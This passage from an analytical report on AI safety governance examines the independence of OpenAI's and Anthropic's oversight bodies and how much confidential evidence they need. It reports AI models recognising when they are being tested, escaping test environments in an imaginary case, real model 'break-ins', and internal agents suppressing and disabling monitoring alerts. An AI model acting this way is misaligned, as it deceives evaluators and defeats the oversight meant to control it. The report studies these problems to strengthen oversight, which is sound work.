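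A member's business ties to competitors are harder to assess, because they can push her in either direction. A stake in a rival gives her a reason to favour delay and managers a fair excuse for keeping secrets from her. But if the rival is planning a similar launch, she may not want to set a strict precedent. Adam D'Angelo, a member of OpenAI's committee, was running Quora when he joined it. Quora's Poe app sells access to chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI, so Quora is both a customer of OpenAI and, in a small way, a competitor. A safety decision at OpenAI could affect his business, but it is hard to say whether that would make him stricter or more lenient.

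Shared beliefs are an even harder problem for independence. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* pointed out in December 2023 that Anthropic's leaders were close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often worry about AI. At least two of the trust's first five members had links to it. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by three lawyers who advised the company on the trust's design, Anthropic's founders believe that they can lead on safety only if they also lead in technology and sales. A trustee who accepts this belief may be too ready to agree that the next launch is necessary.

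Yet some of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman had ties to the same movement. Belief in a company's mission can make a member more willing to challenge managers if she thinks they have strayed from it. Disqualifying people for taking the risks seriously would also be strange. A better answer is to include at least one member who doubts the company's basic strategy.

### Appointment, removal and pay

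A member's ties give her reasons to keep quiet, and the terms of her appointment affect what happens to her if she speaks up. She is in a weak position if the chief executive chose her, sets her fee and can end her term, even if she had never met him before. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that two of the three outside directors behind Altman's 2023 dismissal from OpenAI resigned after his return. The third, D'Angelo, stayed and later joined the safety committee. He has at least shown that he is willing to vote against the chief executive, which no stock exchange's independence test can establish.

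Long, fixed terms make a member harder to punish. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with three-year terms once most of the co-founders have left and their special voting shares have gone. Only about a third of the seats will then come up for election each year, so investors could not quickly replace directors who had delayed a profitable model, but removing negligent directors might also take longer.

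Pay can create dependence even without shares. A fee of $200,000 would mean little to a retired bank chairman but could be most of an academic's income. The stock exchanges ignore board fees when judging independence because every director gets them. A safety committee should probably consider how much of a candidate's income the fee would make up. Cutting the fee to almost nothing would not help much, because then only rich people and those with another employer could afford to serve.

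### OpenAI's two boards

Sam Altman's seat on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was an especially clear conflict of interest because the committee checks his release decisions. He was removed in September 2024, a few months after announcing that he would lead it. Fortune reported that the removal appeared to be a response to concerns about conflicts of interest.

His departure did not separate the committee from OpenAI's commercial side. In November 2025, three of the nonprofit committee's four members, all except the chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the commercial company's board (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Bret Taylor chairs both the nonprofit's board and the company's, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

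Suppose the three members who sit on both the committee and the commercial board think a launch is slightly too risky, but delaying it by a month would cost $500 million in sales. On the committee, they are supposed to put safety ahead of money, as OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On the commercial board, they also have to consider shareholders' returns, and they will hear managers explain why sales fell short. They may well vote for the delay anyway, but holding both seats gives them a reason not to, and OpenAI could have avoided this overlap.

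The main argument for the overlap is that members hear what managers tell the commercial board. Observers can get this benefit without the conflict. Kolter already has what O'Brien calls "full observation rights" at the commercial board's meetings and can see the information it gets about AI safety decisions. Paul Christiano is also an observer there. OpenAI could give every committee member the same status. If the other three members are still on both boards, they can outvote Kolter and Christiano three to two.

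Even a member who sits only on the nonprofit foundation's board faces some financial pressure. The foundation owns 26% of the commercial company, so each $100 billion in the company's value is worth $26 billion to the foundation. Its directors cannot keep this money, but people who run a charity generally want it to have more to give away.

### Kolter and Gray Swan

Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup. When he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon University both described him as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser and as chief expert at the engineering company Bosch. It is unclear whether he still holds either post. There also seem to be no published terms for when he would recuse himself from a decision because of either one.

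The tie matters because almost every frontier developer is a potential customer for an AI security firm. If OpenAI were a customer, Kolter would be overseeing a company that paid his own firm. If the firm worked only for OpenAI's rivals, OpenAI's managers might hesitate to show him their unreleased models.

Even if the exchange tests applied here, they would be a poor guide. If Gray Swan had revenue of $5 million, including $900,000 from OpenAI, losing that 18% would hurt the firm, but the payment would fall below the NYSE's $1 million threshold. It would exceed Nasdaq's limit of $250,000 for a firm with that revenue, but would disqualify Kolter only if he were an executive or controlling shareholder, not if he were an adviser with a minority stake.

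Kolter's other ties look weaker than his tie to Gray Swan. O'Brien reports that he was close enough to OpenAI's founders to attend their launch party at an AI conference in 2015, but that probably means little, given how small the field was then. He has a senior university post that he would keep if OpenAI dropped him, which makes him more independent. OpenAI should explain the Gray Swan tie by publishing whether it buys anything from the firm and who decides when Kolter should stand aside.

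### Christiano's recusals

Christiano has had closer ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic than almost anyone else who oversees either company. He left OpenAI in 2021 and became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. He gave up that seat in April 2024 to work for the US government, which he still advises.

None of this would disqualify him under the exchange tests, because he left OpenAI about five years before joining its nonprofit board. A financial interest in OpenAI kept from his years as an employee would matter more than the old job, but the announcement of his appointment does not address whether he has one.

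His published recusals protect the government rather than the committee. In his government post, he will give up model evaluations and recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI. This stops him from using a public post to help a company he oversees or to judge its competitors. It also takes one of the government's most experienced evaluators off the work he probably does best, so the public loses some of his expertise when he strengthens OpenAI's committee.

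The announcement gives no matching terms for his work at OpenAI. The committee might, for example, have to decide whether to share details of a dangerous fault with Anthropic, where he used to be a trustee, or judge a safeguard based on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method he helped to develop. Neither case seems to call for recusal, since his experience would be the main reason to ask him. But the other members should know about the connection when they weigh his advice.

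Christiano's public statements are better evidence of his independence than his career history. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Having said this publicly, he would be embarrassed to approve a doubtful launch.

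A critic who joins the committee still has influence to lose. Christiano joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly, so he might let a small problem pass to keep his influence for a bigger one. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether he had done so. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

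### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's trustees have fewer financial conflicts than the members of most such bodies. They own no Anthropic shares, get none of its profits and are paid only for their time and service, the company said when Ben Bernanke joined them in July 2026. The trust's special shares carry no economic rights, according to NDTV Profit. A trustee who favours a delay therefore loses no money if the share price falls. Anthropic did not say how much the trustees earn, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether any of them depends on the fee.

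The main doubt about the trustees' independence is who chose them. Anthropic's board picked the first five, with the founders involved, and only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained by October 2026. Anthropic announced in January that two others, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had finished their terms. Trustees now elect new trustees, but the original trustees chose their first successors, and people often elect others who think as they do. This influence fades with time. Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs both had distinguished careers before Anthropic existed and do not need its approval.

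The company has also kept a say in later appointments. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about them and consider their views. Trustees serve one-year terms, so if this rule applies to reappointments, the chief executive can comment every year on whether each trustee should stay. He has no veto, and consultation could help the trustees avoid a bad choice. But a trustee may be uneasy about criticising him if her colleagues will later ask his opinion of her.

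A single term of four or five years would remove that pressure, but it would also keep a poor trustee in place for longer. The longer term might give trustees more time to learn the job. According to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, at least nine people have held the trust's five seats since 2023, and one seat was still empty after Stubbs arrived.

Trustees' other jobs explain some of this turnover. Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with its policy work. Christiano left four months later for his government job. Of the founding trustees, they probably knew the most about the dangers of advanced AI, and Anthropic's trust has not replaced them with anyone with a similar background.

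### Strict tests against loose ones

People who favour strict tests can point out that bias is hard to detect, especially in oneself. A committee also has to reassure outsiders, who cannot watch it work and must judge it mainly by its members' ties to the company. If a member who owns shares in the company approves a model that later does serious harm, few people will believe she judged the evidence fairly, even if she did. A committee that lacks technical expertise can hire advisers, but its members have to be impartial themselves.

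The case for looser independence tests is that members without technical expertise depend on managers' account of a safety evaluation. That dependence may bias them more than a modest shareholding would, and a strict rule on past employment would exclude most of the candidates who could check the account themselves.

A strict independence rule could leave OpenAI's committee with only the members closest to the business. Barring all former OpenAI employees would remove Christiano. Barring anyone with an interest in a firm that might sell services to AI developers would remove Kolter, if he still has an interest in Gray Swan. The three remaining members would be those who also sat on the commercial board in 2025, and none of them is an AI researcher.

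But the two sides are partly arguing about different ties. A candidate can sell her shares without losing any knowledge of safety evaluations, but she cannot undo a past job at a developer, which may be where she learned to evaluate models. AI companies could therefore be very strict about financial ties and future jobs while losing little expertise, and fairly relaxed about past employment. The exchanges do almost the reverse, setting no limit on shares but banning former employees for three years.

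Companies can also look for people in neighbouring fields. UA.News reports that Stubbs has written about the difficulty of reproducing research that uses AI, because models can give different answers to the same question. He has spent his career working with noisy measurements and does not need a job from an AI developer. Someone like him could see that 40 clean runs were too few, though he might need help to judge whether the model had recognised that it was being tested.

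### What each remedy costs

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a member's ties to the company. A useful statement would give the size of her shareholding, any money the company pays to her employer or laboratory, and the name of the person who decides when she must stand aside. The company would have to update it at least once a year. The member loses some privacy, and a few candidates may decline to serve for that reason. The greater problem is that the ties remain, and the company may act as if publishing them were enough.

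Divestment, or selling the shares, removes a financial tie almost completely. It can be expensive for the member, who may owe tax and will miss any later gains. Someone with $10 million in shares of a fast-growing developer may turn down the seat instead, and at a private company she may not find a buyer. If the company makes up her losses with a large fee, it replaces one financial tie with another. Even so, divestment seems a reasonable condition for anyone who votes on whether a model is safe. Anthropic already requires it of its trustees, who have much less say over individual models than a risk committee does.

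A cooling-off period makes people wait between working for a company and overseeing it. The three years that stock exchanges require may suit accounting, where the rules change slowly. In AI, a former employee's knowledge would probably fade faster than her loyalty to the company. Someone who left a developer in December 2023 and waited three years would have last worked there on models far weaker than today's, but she might still have her shares and all her friends at the company.

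The wait makes more sense after a member leaves the committee. The company could promise that for two years it won't hire her or buy services from any firm she starts. This deals directly with the professor's hope of winning her first customer, without making her any less expert while she serves. It would deter some younger researchers, who have most of their careers ahead of them, so the company would probably have to pay members more or recruit more people who already have permanent posts.

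Recusal works well only when conflicts are rare. If Gray Swan were bidding for a contract with OpenAI, Kolter could leave the room while his colleagues chose a supplier, and the committee would lose little. But if Gray Swan had tested a model just before launch, and the dispute was about whether its tests were good enough, full recusal would remove Kolter, the committee's chair and one of its two AI specialists, when the other members most needed him. If Christiano also had to stand aside, perhaps because a close friend had designed the safeguard, the three members with commercial board seats would decide alone.

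A narrower recusal would often be enough. Kolter could put his interest on record, answer technical questions, and leave before the discussion and vote. An outside specialist with no tie to Gray Swan could review its tests before the meeting. The committee would need to choose that specialist in advance, because finding someone suitable and clearing them to see secret material could take weeks, and the launch might be days away.

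Mixing experts with unconnected members addresses ties that no company can remove, such as friendship and shared belief, but only if both groups have real power. On a committee of five, two members might be AI specialists with past ties to the industry, and three might have no ties to it. If a simple majority can approve a launch, the three can ignore both specialists or follow them without thinking. The committee could instead require support from at least one specialist and at least two of the unconnected members. A specialist friendly to the company could not then push a model through alone, and the unconnected members could not approve one over the objections of the two members who understood the tests. The drawback is that either group could hold up a safe model, and managers would object whenever that happened.

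## How much confidential information a challenge requires

A specialist who can block a launch still needs information to base an objection on. Suppose the committee in the imaginary case refused to rely on 40 clean runs, and the engineers have come back with 300. Managers report no serious failure in any of them and ask for approval. This is much stronger evidence, because a model that escaped in 1.5% of runs would have only about a 1% chance of completing 300 without an escape. But the managers have not explained how the engineers chose the tasks, what they counted as serious, or whether any of them disagreed. The company treats most of that information as proprietary and keeps it secret.

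### Five levels of access

A member's access can stop at any of five levels, each of which adds to the one before.

| What the member sees | What she can challenge | What she still cannot challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion alone | Whether the company followed its own procedure, and whether the conclusion would justify a launch if it were true | Whether the conclusion is true |
| A report with its methods | The number of runs, the type of test and the reasoning | Whether the report matches the results, and what its writers left out |
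| Raw results and staff disagreements | How staff scored the runs, which runs they dropped, and whether the summary is too confident | Anything that nobody tested |
| The results of new tests she can order | Gaps in the testing, and whether a repair works on fresh tasks | Causes that lie in how the company trained the model |
| Training details and the model itself | Whether training could have taught the model to hide a fault, and whether it has abilities that ordinary tests miss | Claims that no known method can settle |

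Few committee members could make use of training details or the model itself. A retired judge, for example, could not analyze a frontier model's weights. The committee therefore needs the right to send in a specialist who examines this material and reports to the committee, not to the managers.

### What 300 clean runs can show

When a test produces no failures, statisticians can use the rule of three, which divides three by the number of runs to get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 300 runs the bound is 1%, by the same calculation as for the 40 runs (0.99^300 is about 5%). The true rate could be far lower, or zero. But if customers use the model a million times in comparable ways, the result is compatible with up to 10,000 serious failures. To lower that to 100, the engineers would need 30,000 runs without a failure.

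This calculation needs only the number of runs. Judging whether the tests are comparable to real use is harder, and a member has to see how the engineers chose the tasks. The 300 runs might consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each. If the model nearly always does the same thing when given the same task, the engineers have learned about 30 situations, and the upper bound on the share of such situations in which it fails is about 10%. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan describes the company's own warning that results can also change with the order of the answers or with a switch from multiple-choice to open questions. A decent report would list the tasks, but it might leave out those the engineers tried and then dropped, which the member would have to look for in the raw records.

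A committee member also has to know how many hours and attempts the testers put into each task, and what tools they had. Suppose a safeguard against misuse fails once in every 200 attacks. Testers who made 300 single attempts would still have a 22% chance of finding no failures, while an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 39% chance of getting through at least once. Single attempts can also miss problems that build up over a conversation. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that a model may handle the first message well and respond badly by the fifth. OpenAI has acknowledged, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), that its adversarial auditors' findings depend on their access and resources and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use.

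The hardest thing to find out is whether the model suspected a test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one such test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's announcement, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

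If the same 96% applied to the imaginary launch, the model would have suspected a test in all but 12 of the 300 runs. A member who trusted only those 12 would have an upper bound of about 22% instead of 1%. That is probably too pessimistic, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, tools that examine the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made. Excluding 43% of the 300 runs would leave 171 and give an upper bound of about 1.7%.

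The gap between 1.7% and 22% could decide the vote, and a report might not help to close it. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness of a test changes the model's behaviour. One way to find out is to run the same tasks with and without the clues that reveal the test. The committee would need to be able to order that experiment, and it might also need a specialist to examine the model's internal activity.

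Finally, someone has to judge which failures count as "serious". Suppose an automatic scorer flagged nine of the 300 runs, and the engineers read them and judged all nine harmless. If two were actually serious, the upper bound would rise to about 2.1%, or 21,000 failures in a million uses. Someone with only the report would have no reason to ask about the nine runs. With the raw results, she could read them in an afternoon, and it would be most useful to start with any that two engineers disagreed about.

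### Faults that managers do not know about

Managers can also leave things out because they don't know them. When Anthropic first reported break-ins by its models, in July 2026, it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, staff assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Managers briefing a committee in July would have reported three incidents and believed that the count was right. The outside evaluator's request for raw records led to the correction before the evaluator had read them.

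The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not cover some contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) explains that an internal setting had turned off both the filters and the logging, so the monitoring systems never received the traffic and only the original transcripts could reveal it. The company's February risk report had not treated the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model and found no clear malicious use.

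Better reports would not have revealed either fault, because the people writing them did not know about it. Access to the raw records would not have guaranteed its discovery either, since a committee member with the right to read 133 million conversations would probably not have opened the right one. But she might have asked which systems the filters covered and requested a sample from each, which is how auditors often find this kind of gap.

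According to the same Russian-language account, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it assess the honesty of the company's August risk report. According to the resulting review, the report was mostly candid, but one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed, and the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A committee that had only the report could not have made either objection.

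### How researchers grade access for audits

Researchers have asked a similar question about outside auditors. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), an influential early paper by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, argues that an auditor who can only send a model questions and read its answers sees only the failures she happens to trigger. With the model's weights, she can calculate which inputs are most likely to break a safeguard, examine the model's internal activity, or retrain it slightly to check for a hidden dangerous ability. The paper also argues that auditors should see material outside the model, such as training methods, code, documents and the company's own test results.

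*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest level is an audit of a particular system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for access that is deep, secure and timely. Timing matters especially to a committee, because it cannot stop a launch if the records arrive a month later, even if they are complete.

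Anthropic has its own scale for outside evaluators, with three tiers described in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Organisations in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. The highest tier adds access comparable to an employee's, and in October 2026 only METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had it. Six of its researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools. They can see most of what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

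These scales are for people who do technical work full time, so a committee can't simply adopt the top tier for its members. Because a committee has to make decisions, while auditors mostly assess and report, it has a greater need for a record of where the company's own staff disagree. If two engineers have argued for a week about whether a repair works, the committee can start from their argument, which saves much of the work of finding the weak point.

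### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with different amounts of access, so comparing its reviews can help show how access affects a reviewer's judgement. The clearest case is the section on automated research in the February 2026 report. Anthropic argued there that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about how people used the model.

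METR (2026) saw the report, additional non-public material that Anthropic supplied for the review, and some information from an earlier review. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions was a problem. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

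METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed with the conclusion because its own evaluations indicated that the model could not do the necessary research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported since the model's release that it had automated any of those fields. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

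Finding the faults that METR identified required different levels of access. Anyone with a proper account of the methods could object to the sample size or the answer options. A reader would need the individual answers, or a full count of them, to discover that a blank was treated as a "no". METR could support the conclusion only with tests that were not in the report. A committee voting before the release would have had less evidence than METR, because the model had not yet gone months without a public report of trouble. The committee would have had to rely on new tests or approve the model on evidence that METR thought inadequate.

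METR had raised a different problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a draft internal review and five passages left out of the public version, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the assessment of its behaviour. The unpublished passages did not settle this, because the concern was about the tests themselves.

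Reviewers' access to the evidence behind the August 2026 report varied by subject. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the private report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold, which is meant to alert the company before the danger becomes serious.

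METR kept agreeing that the risk was low, but the extra access may still have been useful, partly because a committee has more to decide than whether a catastrophe is likely. If a model may have crossed a warning threshold, the committee can demand stronger safeguards or more frequent tests without stopping anything. Deeper access also lets an evaluator draw firmer conclusions. METR wrote in its June 2026 progress report that such access had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats it attached to earlier projects. This is the experience of one evaluator, mostly at one company, and none of these reviews shows how often deeper access would reverse a decision to launch.

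### The case for secrecy

Companies have real reasons to limit who sees safety information, since some of it would help people misuse a model and some would help competitors build one. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based on interviews with researchers and sensitive data such as unreleased models' test scores. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks that worried METR worse.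 He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

This is a good reason not to publish the details, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a committee. METR saw the evidence before Anthropic redacted it for publication. A committee member who reads only the published version knows no more than a journalist, so members should at least get the unredacted version.

Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak. If 300 employees can already open the test transcripts, a committee of five adds less than 2% to the number of people who could leak them. The risk may rise by more than that, because outside members have other jobs, use other computers and are attractive targets for spies. The company can deal with most of this added risk by having members read the most sensitive files in its offices, on its machines.

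Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold information when a committee member has a stake in a competitor. Managers would be right not to show details of a new training method to someone who advises a rival, but they should then show the details to another member or a specialist who doesn't have that conflict. If nobody on the committee can see them, the company has probably appointed the wrong people.

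Architecture is a harder case, since Anthropic doesn't share it even with METR. A committee can usually judge a launch without knowing the architecture, but it would need to know if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers often use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The monitor would catch less under such a design. Managers could tell the committee about this effect without disclosing the design itself.

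Some tests for weapons risks may draw on classified information, which a member without security clearance cannot lawfully see, even if the company trusts her. Getting clearance can take months, and a foreign citizen may not get it at all. A committee that expects such cases needs at least one cleared member. If it has none, a cleared government tester could tell the committee in unclassified terms how many attempts succeeded and how confident the testers are. Members without clearance would have to rely on that person's word, so they should know beforehand who it will be.

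The practical objection to full access is that it gives people too much to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says of METR's team that "employee-level access means employee-level volume" and that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up. Part-time committee members would find it even harder, since reading 300 transcripts at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours.

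A member can instead read a random sample of 30 transcripts, which would take her ten hours. The sample is useful only if managers don't choose it. If the engineers had misjudged 10% of the 300 runs, the sample would include at least one error about 96% of the time. If they had misjudged only three runs, it would include at least one about 27% of the time. A random sample is therefore good for detecting sloppy scoring but poor for detecting rare failures, so she should also ask for every run that a scorer flagged or that staff disputed.

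Every other reason for secrecy raises the same problem. Managers who decide what the committee sees also decide what it can question. Even an honest engineer will naturally leave a disputed run out of the file if they think it is trivial. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers have the same worry about outside reviews, where AI companies may have too much influence because they control access and publication.

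Infobae reports that Anthropic can demand redactions to METR's publications only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. A similar rule for the files a committee receives could be a workable compromise. Managers would list anything they withheld and explain why, and the committee could send someone acceptable to both sides to check the withheld material. A member who knows that two of the 300 transcripts are missing can at least refuse to vote until someone independent has read them.

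### Which decisions need which access

Giving members all the information for every decision would waste their time and expose secrets for little benefit. How much they need depends mostly on how bad a mistake would be, how easily the company could reverse it, and whether there is evidence from real use.

| Decision | Access the committee needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Release a small update to a model already in use | A report with its methods | Months of use give the committee something to compare it with |
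| Release a more capable frontier model | Raw results, staff disagreements and power to order new tests | There is no record of use, and a fault could spread before anyone notices |
| Let employees use a new model inside the company | Raw results and power to order new tests of both the model and its monitors | Outsiders cannot see what goes wrong |
| Decide how tightly to guard a model against theft | A report with its methods, plus the raw results of mock break-ins | Members need to know who got in, but the exact layout of the defences would mainly help a thief |
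| Respond to an incident | Raw records, then training details and the model itself if the cause is unclear | A summary written in the first week is often wrong |
| Approve a general policy on acceptable uses | A report with its methods, including error rates for the groups affected | The main dispute is about who may be harmed |

A body that appoints directors, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, can usually manage with less confidential information. It needs unredacted reports and an occasional outside opinion on whether to believe them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), points out that the trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not, and recommends that it request one next time. This seems right, since the trustees lack testing experience.

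The levels in the table are starting points. The committee should be able to demand more information when staff disagree, when managers have changed a test since the last decision, or when the model appears to have recognised that it was being tested. It shouldn't need permission from the executive who wants to launch, though whether it has a legal right to the information is a separate question.

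For the imaginary launch, this would fit into the two weeks. On the first day, a member could ask for the transcripts and the disputed runs, and order 300 runs on new tasks. If each run took two hours and the company could do 50 at once, the new runs would take 12 hours, though writing good tasks might take several days. If the model escaped again, the committee would need to have a specialist examine the training records, and the company would have to delay the launch.

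## How managers' information reaches the committee

To ask for the disputed runs, a committee member has to know that a launch is coming and that somebody disputed them. She usually learns both from managers. OpenAI has published a good deal about how its managers' findings reach its Safety and Security Committee, and a 2026 trial added sworn testimony, but outsiders still know very little about what the committee saw in any particular case.

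### From a test to the committee at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out most of the steps by which managers' information reaches the committee. The published version predates the company's restructuring. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming.

If the imaginary launch were OpenAI's, the testers would be the first to handle the three escapes. They run automated evaluations for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with pass marks that staff set in advance. They put the results and any "noteworthy observations" in a Capabilities Report. If the model escaped during a hacking exercise, the score might show only whether it finished the exercise. A tester who blamed the test environment rather than the model could, in good faith,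 leave the escapes out of the report.

Some models may never be reported on, because the framework covers an incremental update only if its abilities have grown unexpectedly, and somebody has to notice that growth first. The model can also interfere with the evidence. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's attorney general noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

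The report goes next to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders. If the scores are below the pass marks, the group can recommend taking no further action. It can also delay the launch by asking for a deeper investigation. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the group reads a second report on the safeguards and remaining risk, and can recommend a launch, more tests or stronger protection.

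The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. The group could therefore recommend a launch even if every member except the chair had doubts. The framework requires a record of the group's decision and reasoning but does not mention a record of dissent. The group is also supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible for small problems, but it could lead the group to propose extra monitoring when it would otherwise have proposed waiting a month.

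The chief executive or his designee then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". This keeps a few advisers from blocking a launch by never finishing their review, but it also lets him avoid an unfavorable review by acting before it is finished.

If a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safety requirements. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. The committee would then be discussing how much the launch adds to the risk that already exists, and managers would have supplied most of the facts about that existing risk.

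The framework brings in the Safety and Security Committee only after these steps. The committee gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports and information from the company's leaders. The board can reverse a decision. But the framework doesn't set a deadline for when the committee must receive its papers, or require anyone to send it the two reports. Whoever prepares the committee's briefing can shorten them, and if the briefing comes the day before a launch, the committee has little time to ask for the originals.

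A doubt can disappear before it reaches the committee even if everyone is honest. If a tester, an adviser, an executive and the person who writes the slides each have an 80% chance of passing it on, the chance that it reaches the committee is 0.8^4, or about 41%.

### The two newer documents

OpenAI published a second set of rules in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and the new document refers readers to the framework for decisions about deployment.

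OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires staff to write down why they consider a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. A committee should want this record. In the imaginary launch, one such condition might be that the repaired model reaches the internet from a test environment. A member who had read this would know that a fourth escape meant the whole decision had to be reconsidered.

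The document does not require anyone to send her that justification, however. It provides for a presentation to the committee on material changes to the framework itself, a process that the legal department oversees. After an incident, staff assess its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams", but the passages on incidents do not mention the committee. OpenAI may well tell the committee about serious incidents anyway, but only after managers have decided which ones are serious.

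OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes earlier safety reviews. A model needs one before it moves from research to employee use and another before outside release. This is an improvement, because a model can do harm before it is sold. But the wording on oversight is weak. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee, whereas under the Preparedness Framework the group reviews each deployment within its scope. One verb in a blog post may not mean much, but the rewritten framework should state whether this review and oversight are mandatory.

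OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would become a safety case, an argument that links each claim about risk to its evidence. A committee could find a missing step much faster in a safety case than in a slide. The people who want to continue the run would presumably still write most of the safety case.

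### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

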